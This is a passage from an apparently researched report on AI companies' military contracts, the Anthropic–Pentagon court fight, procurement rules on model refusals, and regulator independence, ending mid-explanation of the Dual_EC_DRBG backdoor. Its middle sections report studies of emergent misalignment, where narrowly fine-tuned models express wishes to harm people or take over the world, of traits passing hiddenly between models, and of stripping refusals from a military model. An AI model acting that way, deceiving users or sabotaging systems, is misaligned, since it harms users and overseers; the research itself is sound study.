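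The government argues that elected leaders and their appointees should set military policy, within laws that Congress passes. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. A missile manufacturer does not choose its customer's targets, and few people would want it to. After an early court victory, the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, said that control of the military belongs to the Commander-in-Chief and the department, "not a tech company" (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*).

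A further, practical argument is that a commander who needs an answer in minutes can't depend on a company's executives being awake and agreeing. Michael said that at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. Even without such calls, officers might not know whether a new operation would breach the supplier's terms. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier reserving control over lawful uses of a system the military relies on.

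Some critics of military AI share part of this view. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of AI companies, said it was worrying for private corporations to make decisions in warfare that are ultimately a state's responsibility. She was objecting to companies loosening the limits on military AI as well as setting them.

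Anthropic did not claim a general right to decide military policy. Amodei said it had never objected to particular operations, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Manufacturers commonly warn customers about what their products can't safely do, and the ban on lethal autonomous warfare was partly such a warning. The ban on mass surveillance is harder to defend as a safety warning, because Anthropic also thought existing law permitted too much.

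The democratic argument is strong when elected representatives have debated a use and set limits on it, but weaker when "lawful" means whatever the executive's own lawyers approve, perhaps in secret, under laws older than the technology. Even if the government alone should decide how to use AI in war, a company may still decline to take part. The government's case therefore supports choosing another supplier much more strongly than it supports stopping unrelated companies from buying Claude.

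### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon made two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts, as its appeal brief explained (Anthropic, 2026). In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation, along with Trump's and Hegseth's orders, on 26 March. On 27 August she ruled mostly for Anthropic without a trial because the important facts were not in dispute.

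Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To win on this point, Anthropic had to show that the Constitution protected its speech, that the punishment would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. The government could still have won by proving that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused the terms quietly, but Lin found that it had not proved this. The Pentagon had known about the restrictions for two years and raised a supply-chain risk only after the argument became public.

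The judge also rejected the government's security argument. Once the Pentagon installs a Claude model, Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. As the case went on, the government stopped arguing that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might secretly corrupt a future version. At a July hearing, its lawyers said AI models were "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not inspect them like hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). This worry is reasonable, because testing probably can't find every hidden fault in a model. But it applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than other AI models.

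Several other findings went against the government:

- Anthropic had no chance to respond before the punishment began.
- The law in question concerns sabotage by an adversary, and openly insisting on contract terms is not sabotage.
- The Pentagon did not explain why milder measures would not work.
- Michael, who wrote the risk assessment, was also negotiating the contract, and the Pentagon's own rules assign such assessments to its intelligence chief.

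The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to ban military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin's ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose other suppliers. Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that Lin did not decide whether a company's choices about how customers may use its technology are themselves protected speech.

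The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while it considered the case, so the Pentagon could keep removing Claude despite Lin's order. On 25 September it ruled two to one for the government. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk in its own and its contractors' systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also found that Hegseth had acted constitutionally, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

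The courts disagree in part about why the government acted. In its April order, which The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes, the D.C. Circuit said the "impetus" was Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses in its contract. That makes the designation look like a decision about what to buy. Lin thought the main reason was Anthropic's public criticism, which makes the designation look like retaliation. Michael's memo gives both reasons, so there is some support for each reading. The ban on unrelated business fits Lin's reading better, because it would do little to keep a faulty model out of military systems.

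The D.C. Circuit's ruling may make companies more cautious about refusing terms. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling widens the meaning of a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). In asking the full court to rehear the case, Anthropic similarly argues that companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

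The full court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. The government has also appealed against Lin's March order, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

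### What did the other companies accept?

OpenAI, Google and xAI soon reached agreements to put their models on classified networks. The contract documents The Intercept obtained show much less about Google and xAI than about OpenAI.

| Company | Limits the company described to The Intercept | What the released papers show about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions | A section called "System Oversight", which the government blacked out completely |
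| Google | None, as it did not comment | No such section |
| xAI | None, as it did not comment | No such section |

The government has released OpenAI's agreement for classified networks but not the equivalent papers for Google and xAI. Their agreements may contain a similar section, so the lack of published papers is not evidence that they accepted weaker oversight. Hegseth's January order suggests that all three agreements include "any lawful use" language, though the released papers don't confirm this for Google or xAI.

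OpenAI signed its agreement on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. Its stated limits cover both of the uses that Anthropic had refused to allow, yet the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI and not from Anthropic. The Intercept concluded that OpenAI's agreement allows any use the government considers legal. If so, a ban on surveillance in the agreement may forbid only surveillance that is already illegal. OpenAI says its signed contract contains the limits, but without the full text, outsiders can't tell whether the limits give the company any power that the law doesn't already provide.

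A company that refuses a contract term has little bargaining power if its rivals will accept that term. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had other suppliers to choose from. However, a group of employees at its rivals OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit case in a personal capacity.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

A released version of OpenAI's Pentagon contract, numbered P00003, covers what the company's model would refuse as well as what the Pentagon could use it for. It lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things the company would test and refine, and defines them as models that are "designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates".

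OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny agreeing to this. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the wording in a draft, OpenAI rejected it, and the final contract doesn't include it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase doesn't appear in any active contract with the company.

Several facts cast doubt on whether the document was only a draft. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and the document is not marked as a draft. Another paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, records OpenAI's agreement to an expanded version P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed that the released document was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation, and days later said that the correct document would follow. The 27 February update has the same heading about Mission Models, but the government blacked out the text beneath it.

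The papers are good evidence that the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refused, but only weak evidence that OpenAI promised one. Government offices sometimes release the wrong file, and the February signature could refer to a corrected version with the same number. Publishing the signed version would probably settle whether OpenAI agreed to the wording.

The phrase could also mean several things. Khlaaf took it to mean "little or no safeguards", but a military customer has innocent reasons to want fewer refusals. A model that won't discuss explosives is useless to someone defusing a bomb. As an invented example, suppose officers make 10,000 requests and the model refuses 300, of which 290 are proper requests and 10 are illegal ones. If OpenAI corrected only the mistakes, the refusal rate would fall from 3% to 0.1%. It could fall further only if the model helped with illegal requests. A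 contract that measured only the overall rate would reward both changes equally, so a better one would measure mistaken refusals separately.

### The clause for civilian agencies

In March 2026, a few days after the Pentagon designated Anthropic, GSA published the first draft of its standard AI clause. The draft gave the government a licence to use a supplier's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode the supplier's terms of service. Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of a supplier's discretionary policies. The law firm Baker Botts described this as turning the Pentagon's demand of Anthropic into a standard term for every AI supplier.

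The word "discretionary" presumably left room for refusals that the law requires. Baker Botts thought suppliers could comply by changing filters, instructions and restrictions on use, without retraining their models. It also noticed that the draft's limits on refusals conflicted with its requirement for truthful answers. Companies make models refuse some questions because the models can't answer them reliably. If a model may no longer decline to estimate a safe drug dose, for example, it might guess.

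In its June draft, GSA dropped the ban on refusals and narrowed the licence. The new licence would let the government use the model only for the purposes in its contract, and only with commercially available features, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). If an agency bought a model to summarise customs reports and later wanted it to track protesters, the March licence would have covered any lawful tracking. Under the June draft, the agency would need a contract that included tracking.

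Both drafts also contained rules about what models may say. Under a presidential order from July 2025, federal agencies should not buy models with built-in "ideological biases or social agendas". The March draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as examples of forbidden "ideological dogmas". It would have let the government test models against secret criteria and suspend those that failed. The June draft removed the reference to diversity but still required suppliers to develop models according to "unbiased AI principles". It also required the government to explain an alleged breach and give the supplier time to fix it.

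These principles come from the government as a whole, not its security agencies. They may be more likely than the Pentagon's terms to affect public models, because civilian agencies often buy ordinary commercial versions. A company could maintain a separate version for the government, but a small developer might find it cheaper to change its only model for everyone.

### Have the public models changed?

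The clearest changes are in company policies. In January 2024, OpenAI removed a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people. It explained that some national-security work, such as a cybersecurity project with the Pentagon's research agency, fitted its mission. In the same year, Anthropic began making exceptions to its policy for selected government customers. In February 2025, Google dropped a promise not to use AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

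All these changes came before the Pentagon contracts of July 2025, so those contracts can't have caused them directly. The companies may have wanted to qualify for such work, or become more sympathetic to it as competition with China increased, or both. The changes mattered most to military customers. OpenAI's rules still prohibited members of the public from asking ChatGPT for help with weapons.

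Government-specific models seem to let companies relax rules for a security customer without relaxing them for everyone. Claude Gov had looser rules while commercial Claude was still refusing requests from public health staff. The disputed OpenAI wording also concerned separate Mission Models. In 2026, the consumer version of ChatGPT refused The Intercept's request to help prioritise targets for drone strikes. That is only one prompt, but the public model would probably have accepted it if the military's rules had spread to it.

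The companies' published rules for model behaviour also keep limits that the Pentagon might dislike. By late 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec said that nobody should use its models to facilitate mass surveillance, and applied this to all deployments. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, directs the model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers only the general-access models, and Anthropic says that some specialised models do not fully fit it. Outsiders can therefore learn little from it about the rules for Claude Gov.

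Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about tests of its new models, show that Claude Opus 4 responded safely to 97.3% of harmful requests in May 2025. Opus 4.1, released in August, a few weeks after the Pentagon contract, responded safely to 98.8%. The public model became slightly stricter, but a few weeks is probably too short for a contract to affect training, and the tests were not designed to measure willingness to help with military work.

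A better test would send the same requests about surveillance, targeting and weapons to successive public models from companies with and without military contracts. If refusals fell only at the companies with contracts, their security customers would be a likely cause. Researchers would also need to check whether the models had become less cautious on all topics, since developers have been trying to reduce needless refusals for ordinary customers.

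## Do models absorb biases and values from security data and training?

A company can loosen a model's rules on purpose, but training a model on security data might also change its behavior in ways nobody intended. Laboratory experiments suggest this could happen, but no published study appears to have measured it in a commercial model. Even in face recognition, where the measurements are best, nobody has separated the effect of police data from that of other photographs.

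A model's "values" can mean three things, all of which researchers can measure without deciding whether the model believes anything:

- **Error patterns**: which people or cases the model gets wrong most often.
- **Default judgements**: what it recommends when its instructions leave the choice open, such as whether to threaten an opponent or negotiate.
- **Readiness to help or refuse**: which requests it carries out and which it declines.

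Public models already differ widely in their default judgements. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) scored how far models escalated in simulated nuclear crises, with 1,000 meaning strategic nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, while Claude's was about 850 in both cases. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a small Llama model escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So if a military version of a model escalates readily, it may simply have inherited that tendency from the public model it was built on.

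### Face recognition errors by group

A face-recognition system can match photographs of two different people (a false positive) or fail to match two photographs of the same person (a false negative). False positives are the mistakes that endanger people the police are not looking for.

The most thorough study of how these errors vary between groups, *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), is now seven years old. It tested 189 algorithms for NIST, the US standards agency, on 18.27 million government photographs of 8.49 million people. These were police mugshots, visa photographs, pictures from applications for immigration benefits, and snapshots of travellers at the border. False positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. In the pictures from immigration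 applications, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces and least common for Eastern European ones. They were also more common for women than for men.

One of the more accurate algorithms wrongly matched about 5 in 100,000 pairs of Polish people of the same sex, and 240 in 100,000 pairs of Vietnamese people. Even low rates like these can produce many wrong matches when police compare one face with a large database. If a database held 100,000 people of the suspect's sex and nationality, a search that compared them one by one would return about 5 wrong candidates for a Polish suspect and 240 for a Vietnamese one.

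Algorithms have improved since 2019, but the gaps remain. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* now compares false positives across 50 groups, based on five regions of birth, five age bands and two sexes. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reported in September that the leading algorithms had changed but the disparities persisted in the latest results. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance*, the worst-served group in NIST's ongoing tests often has more than 100 times as many false positives as the best-served one, though the absolute difference is often below 1%.

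British police used an algorithm with a much larger gap. The National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database returned wrong candidates 0.04% of the time for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people, reaching 9.9% for Black women, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Facial Recognition Bias Claims*. The laboratory found this only in limited circumstances, but police run some 25,000 searches a month. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Britain's data regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the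 problem earlier.

In the British case, the police bought a commercial product that already had the bias. Nothing in the published results suggests that the product learned it from police data.

### Did police data help Chinese algorithms?

Grother and colleagues found that some algorithms from China did not show the usual excess of errors on East Asian faces. Their false positive rates for East Asian people were low, sometimes lower than for white people. It is unclear whether training on police video explains this, because the examples listed include Hikvision, Dahua and Yitu, which all make surveillance technology, but also Tencent, which runs China's largest messaging service, and Toshiba, which is Japanese.

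A simpler explanation is that developers in East Asia train on more East Asian faces, whatever the source. O'Toole's *An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* reported a similar pattern in earlier software. The researchers combined eight Western algorithms into one and five East Asian algorithms into another. At the strict settings required for security uses, each combination was more accurate on faces from its own region. NIST also lists under-representation in the training photographs as a possible cause of false positives.

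Even this explanation is unproven, because Grother and colleagues tested finished algorithms without examining their training data or trying to establish causes. They also used no surveillance video, so their results can't show whether police data made software better at recognising people on street cameras. They note that suppliers usually don't adapt face recognition to a customer's own data.

If developers do train on police data, the data could increase or reduce bias. A mugshot collection with a disproportionate number of Black men might make an algorithm better at telling Black men apart. But police might still search for Black men more often, and more searches can produce more false matches even if the algorithm's error rate falls.

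Researchers could test whether police data affects facial recognition errors by linking NIST's results to the Chinese contract records. They would compare each firm's errors before and after its first police contract, and see whether errors on East Asian faces fell further at firms with data-rich contracts than at firms with data-scarce ones. This would measure accuracy directly, unlike the product counts. But the sample would be small, because few of the thousands of Chinese firms submit algorithms to NIST.

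### Can narrow training change general behaviour?

Fine-tuning a language model for one task may change how it behaves on others. Betley and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in 2025, and Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) describe and repeat it in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws. When asked about unrelated subjects, the model then sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, although the training examples contained nothing of the kind. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A copy trained on secure code did not show this behavior.

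The model's rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. It was about 20% on eight questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions that they had fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein tried to find out how common the effect is. They trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on either secure or insecure code, then asked the open models to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what they would do if a friend betrayed them. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 10, with 10 being fully aligned. The measure of emergent misalignment was

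Δ = average score after secure code − average score after insecure code.

This subtraction removes the damage any fine-tuning might do and leaves the part due to the insecure content. GPT-4o showed the effect again. Among the open models, only the two largest instruction-trained ones showed it in both training runs, with Δ at 3.1 and 4.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 1.0 and 1.2 for Qwen3-235B. Three others showed it in one of their two runs. The models learned the coding task before they started to misbehave. In the seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided the problem and kept 93% of the task performance on average.

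Schreiber and Goldstein warn that a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse less could accidentally produce one that deceives its users and sabotages systems. They did not test this, and their experiment is not a close match because it used code with hidden flaws, which harms the user covertly in a way that a correct answer to a soldier's question about explosives does not. The risk would probably be higher if the training examples rewarded the model for helping with plainly illegal requests or for concealing its actions.

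In the nearest test on a real military model, fine-tuning for military use alone barely changed how often the model refused questions. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, asked 34 models 221 realistic questions that US Army veterans had written and that a model was likely to refuse. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-20b refused 97.0% of them. EdgeRunner 20B, which the company EdgeRunner AI made by fine-tuning gpt-oss-20b for military use, refused 96.7%. A further version, which the company had altered specifically to stop it refusing, refused 29.0%.

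That result comes from one small model, and the test covered only refusals. The military version might have become more deceptive or aggressive without refusing any less. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) later found, in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, that narrow training changes behaviour broadly but unevenly. A model's internal activity on a question before training partly predicted whether it would answer that question badly afterwards. A developer could use such predictions to choose which questions to test most heavily.

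### Traits hidden in harmless data

A model can also acquire a trait from another model's output, even when the output seems unrelated to the trait. In a 2026 *Nature* study, Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that broke the required format, then trained a "student" model on the remaining numbers. The student came to prefer the same animal. They called this subliminal learning and found that misaligned behaviour could also pass from teacher to student.

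A trait can survive many rounds of training one model on another's output. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) taught three copies of a model to favour owls, then kept only their answers made up entirely of digits and punctuation. They trained a fresh copy of the original model on each of these teachers' numbers, used that copy's numbers to train another, and continued for ten generations. The first generation mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers to questions about choosing an animal, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model mentioned them in none of 300 answers. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because they produced plenty of usable numbers, so these rates are probably higher than a typical chain would give.

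They also found that a trait can be present without appearing in the model's output. When they removed the model's standard opening instructions, the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed a shift toward the owl-loving teachers. A safety test under one set of instructions could therefore miss a trait that appears under another.

How much a student model absorbs from its teacher depends mainly on how closely the two models are related. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small student models and compared them with control students whose teachers had no favourite animal. The table shows how often a student favoured its teacher's favourite animal more than every control did, and how much its preference typically rose in those cases.

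| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median rise among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| They were the same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |

The cause is disputed. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that teacher and student must share their starting weights, because otherwise the same pattern in the numbers would not correspond to the same trait in both. Tang and colleagues found some transfer without shared starting weights, even between different model families, though sharing them makes the effect far larger. Their models were tiny by commercial standards, mostly with 160 million weights, and a preference for bears is much simpler than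 a disposition to help with surveillance.

Student models may also pick up traits slightly different from their teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measures how a teacher with one trait affects a student's answers to related questions, and concludes that testing only for the teacher's own trait can miss such effects. A company checking whether a model refuses fewer requests about weapons might also need to check requests about surveillance.

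### From the military version to the public one

Whatever a government-specific model learns stays there unless something carries it back to the public model, and there are three main ways this could happen:

- **Shared weights.** The company could build its next public model on the government version, or blend the two sets of weights. Keeping that version as a separate branch, and never copying its weights back, would prevent this.
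- **Reused training data.** The company could write thousands of examples of good answers to intelligence analysts' questions, then add them to the public model's training because they also teach careful reasoning. To prevent this, it would have to label each dataset with its origin and purpose and exclude those made for security customers.
- **Outputs used for training.** The government version could write practice questions for the public model, or grade its answers. The company would have to keep those outputs and grades out of public training altogether.

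Shared weights would have the largest effect, but they are the easiest to control, and secrecy or ownership rules may forbid moving them.

Reused data is harder to police because a ban on training with government data does not cover examples that the company wrote itself, without government records, to make the model more helpful to soldiers. If the company reuses examples that reward answers its public model would normally refuse to give, the public model may learn to give them, even if nobody intended it.

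The experiments on hidden traits suggest that removing sensitive words from outputs is not enough. They also suggest that the danger is greatest when the public model and the government version share starting weights, as in the first row of the table. This could be true of an update to the current public model. A new generation that the company trains from scratch would be more like the last row, where little passes on.

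Dilution should weaken the effect further, because the students in these experiments trained only on the teacher's numbers, whereas a public model would train on any government outputs alongside far more material from other sources. Vo and colleagues list the effect of such mixing as an open question. There is also no public evidence that any company has trained a public model on outputs from its government version, and the GSA clause forbids this for the contracts it covers.

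### Has anyone measured a change?

No published study appears to have measured whether security work changed the values of a publicly used commercial model. FitzGerald and colleagues' refusal rates allow a rough comparison because they include public models from before and after the Pentagon contracts of July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from before its contract, refused 87.3% of the veterans' questions, and the later GPT-5.2 refused 95.2%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 56.9% and Gemini 3 Flash refused 54.6%, a difference that could be chance with 221 questions.

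These figures contain no evidence that military customers made the public models more willing to answer military questions, and OpenAI's models became less willing. But much else changed between those models. In the same table, Grok 4.1 Fast refused 41.6% of the questions when it answered directly and 83.3% when it reasoned first, which shows how much a technical difference can matter.

A proper test would start with one public model and make two kinds of copy. The researchers would train the first on security work, such as intelligence reports and analysts' corrections. They would train the second on the same amount of similar civilian work, such as insurance investigations. Since both begin from the same model, the effect of the security content on any measure is

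effect = score after security training − score after civilian training.

The measurements could follow *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compares models before and after fine-tuning on eight kinds of misbehaviour, pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one, and also reports refusals and general ability. A test of security training would add simulated crises, requests for surveillance, and legitimate questions that a model should answer. Each kind of copy would need several training runs, because some of Schreiber and Goldstein's models misbehaved in one run but not in another. The researchers would also have to vary the opening instructions, in case a trait appears only under some of them.

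The second stage would test whether the trait passes back to the public model. The researchers would update fresh copies of the public model, some with the security version's data or outputs and others with the civilian version's, in the proportions a company would really use. Any difference between the updated models would show that the trait had passed back.

The test would need many questions to detect a modest change. Suppose that the civilian version refuses 10% of borderline requests and the security version 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% level, the researchers would need roughly

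7.85 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

separate requests for each model, about fourteen times as many as the veterans wrote.

Outsiders could run a version of this test on open models with invented intelligence reports, which would show whether the effect is possible. Only a developer and its government customer could run it on the real data. They could publish the refusal rates without revealing the reports, although the Pentagon might object that this would tell adversaries what its models will and won't do.

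## Can an AI safety regulator stay independent of security agencies?

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which signed the 2025 contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, also belongs to the taskforce that helps test those companies' models, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the CDAO among the first members, along with the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications. The US government therefore buys AI models, depends on a few suppliers it can't replace quickly, and has to find out whether their products are dangerous.

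A bad test result could make the armed forces lose a tool they already use. There is no public evidence that this concern has ever changed the result of an AI test, but it did affect decisions in cryptography and nuclear power.

### Capture and subordination

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Capture can happen without bribery, because regulators may rely on firms for information or hope to work for them later.

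A regulator can also be subordinate to another part of government, which may overrule it, give it orders or take over its work. Suppose a testing body finds that a new model can break into a common type of bank server. The body might keep quiet because it is captured and the company objects to bad publicity, or because it is subordinate and an intelligence agency wants to use the same weakness against foreign banks, even if the company would rather fix it.

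Capture by industry and subordination to government need different remedies. A rule against taking jobs at AI companies would reduce capture but would not stop a minister from ordering the tester to suppress a report. Subordination can also make a tester too harsh. The official who assessed Anthropic as a supply-chain risk was also negotiating its contract, and a testing body that answered to him might have felt pressure to find Claude unsafe.

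### Who tests and who enforces

Britain and the United States have public bodies that test models but can't punish anyone. The European Union has one that can do both.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | European AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | European Commission |
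| Powers | Tests and advises | Tests and advises | Tests and enforces |
| Access to models | Voluntary, including before release | Voluntary, including before release and with safeguards reduced | Can demand it by law |
| Security links | Interim director from an intelligence agency; partnership with a defence laboratory | Chairs TRAINS; can test in classified settings | National security is outside its remit |
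| Funding | £66 million a year | Through NIST | EU budget |

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, when the technology secretary announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference (ADS's *UK AI Security Institute established* (2025)). It describes itself as a research organisation. Its interim director, Adam Beaumont, was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and also advises the prime minister. These careers give AI companies and security agencies a way to influence the institute, but they don't prove bias, since few people from elsewhere have the right experience.

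The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the UK institute's partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory as a turn towards military uses of AI. The UK institute still studies much more than security, including whether AI can manipulate people and whether humans can keep control of it.

CAISI was also called a safety institute until June 2025. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with fewer safeguards, so that it can measure capabilities that a model might otherwise refuse to show. CAISI is also the AI industry's main contact within the government, so it has to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

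### The NSA takes over the threshold

In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the most sensitive testing decisions to security agencies. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gave NIST, CAISI's parent, only a consultative role.

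Developers are then asked to give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes. DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part.

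The government finished its framework for testing AI models in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). CAISI's director had resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that by November CAISI still had no permanent leader, its staff were reporting to the White House, and it had stopped publishing its research.

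Companies still publish some work. In October, Scale AI published a test of models' chemistry risks through its partnership with the centre (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). But Scale is a Pentagon contractor, so this is hardly a substitute for independent publication.

All this looks much more like subordination to an intelligence agency than capture by AI companies. The executive order moved decisions from a civilian standards agency to an intelligence agency, and there is no sign that AI companies asked for that. While the tests remain secret, it is impossible to judge whether the order has made them worse.

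### What Europe leaves out

The European AI Office has far more power over companies than its British and American counterparts. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission, acting through the Office, demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and get access to the models for testing. The Commission can also order developers to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Office has its own conflict, because it promotes European AI while policing the industry.

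The main gap in the EU AI Act is national security, which the EU treaties leave to member states. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a ministry or a private firm runs them.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If a company sells a language model to both the public and the French army, the Act still covers the public product. A version that only the army uses is outside the Act, but the Act would apply if the army lent it to the police for ordinary criminal investigations.

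The exclusion protects the Office from some pressure, because it never has to approve a weapon that a member state wants. But the Office also can't inspect the model versions with the loosest rules. If a military version's training data or outputs changed the company's public model, the Office could test the public model but might never learn why it had changed.

### Why testers need security agencies

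A civilian agency can't do all the testing alone. Finding out whether a model's advice on building a nuclear device would work takes people who know how such devices work, and most of them have security clearances. TRAINS includes ten of the Energy Department's national laboratories for this reason. The NSA also knows about attack methods that no public test includes.

Testing can also help the government defend itself. Rosen and O'Brien note in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* that the June order directs security agencies to prioritize protecting federal systems and to expand access to AI tools for defence. An agency that sees a dangerous model a month early can use the month to repair its own networks.

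Security agencies also have leverage over AI companies. A company risks little by turning down a small research centre, but it will think harder before refusing an agency whose parent department is a large customer. However, the agency may use its leverage to get the model it wants instead of a safer one.

The history of cryptography shows that this help can be real. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, credits the NSA with strengthening part of the Data Encryption Standard, a widely used cipher from the 1970s, and with fixing a later standard for checking that data has not changed. Felten took part in an outside review of NIST's work with the NSA, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology.

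But the NSA also pushed to cut the cipher's key from 64 bits to 56, which reduced the number of keys an attacker would have to try by a factor of 256. Felten found no technical justification for the change and called it a possible early sign of the agency's mixed motives. The NSA both protects American communications and breaks into other people's, so a hidden weakness can be useful to it.

### How a standard got a back door

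NIST's worst experience with the NSA involved Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random-looking numbers for encryption keys. Anyone who can predict those numbers can work out the keys and read the encrypted messages.

The method uses two published points on a mathematical curve, P and Q, and a secret number, s. Multiplying a point by s is easy, but working back from the result to s is practically impossible. At each step the generator

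1. calculates s·Q and outputs most of the digits of its horizontal coordinate
2. calculates s·P and uses its horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

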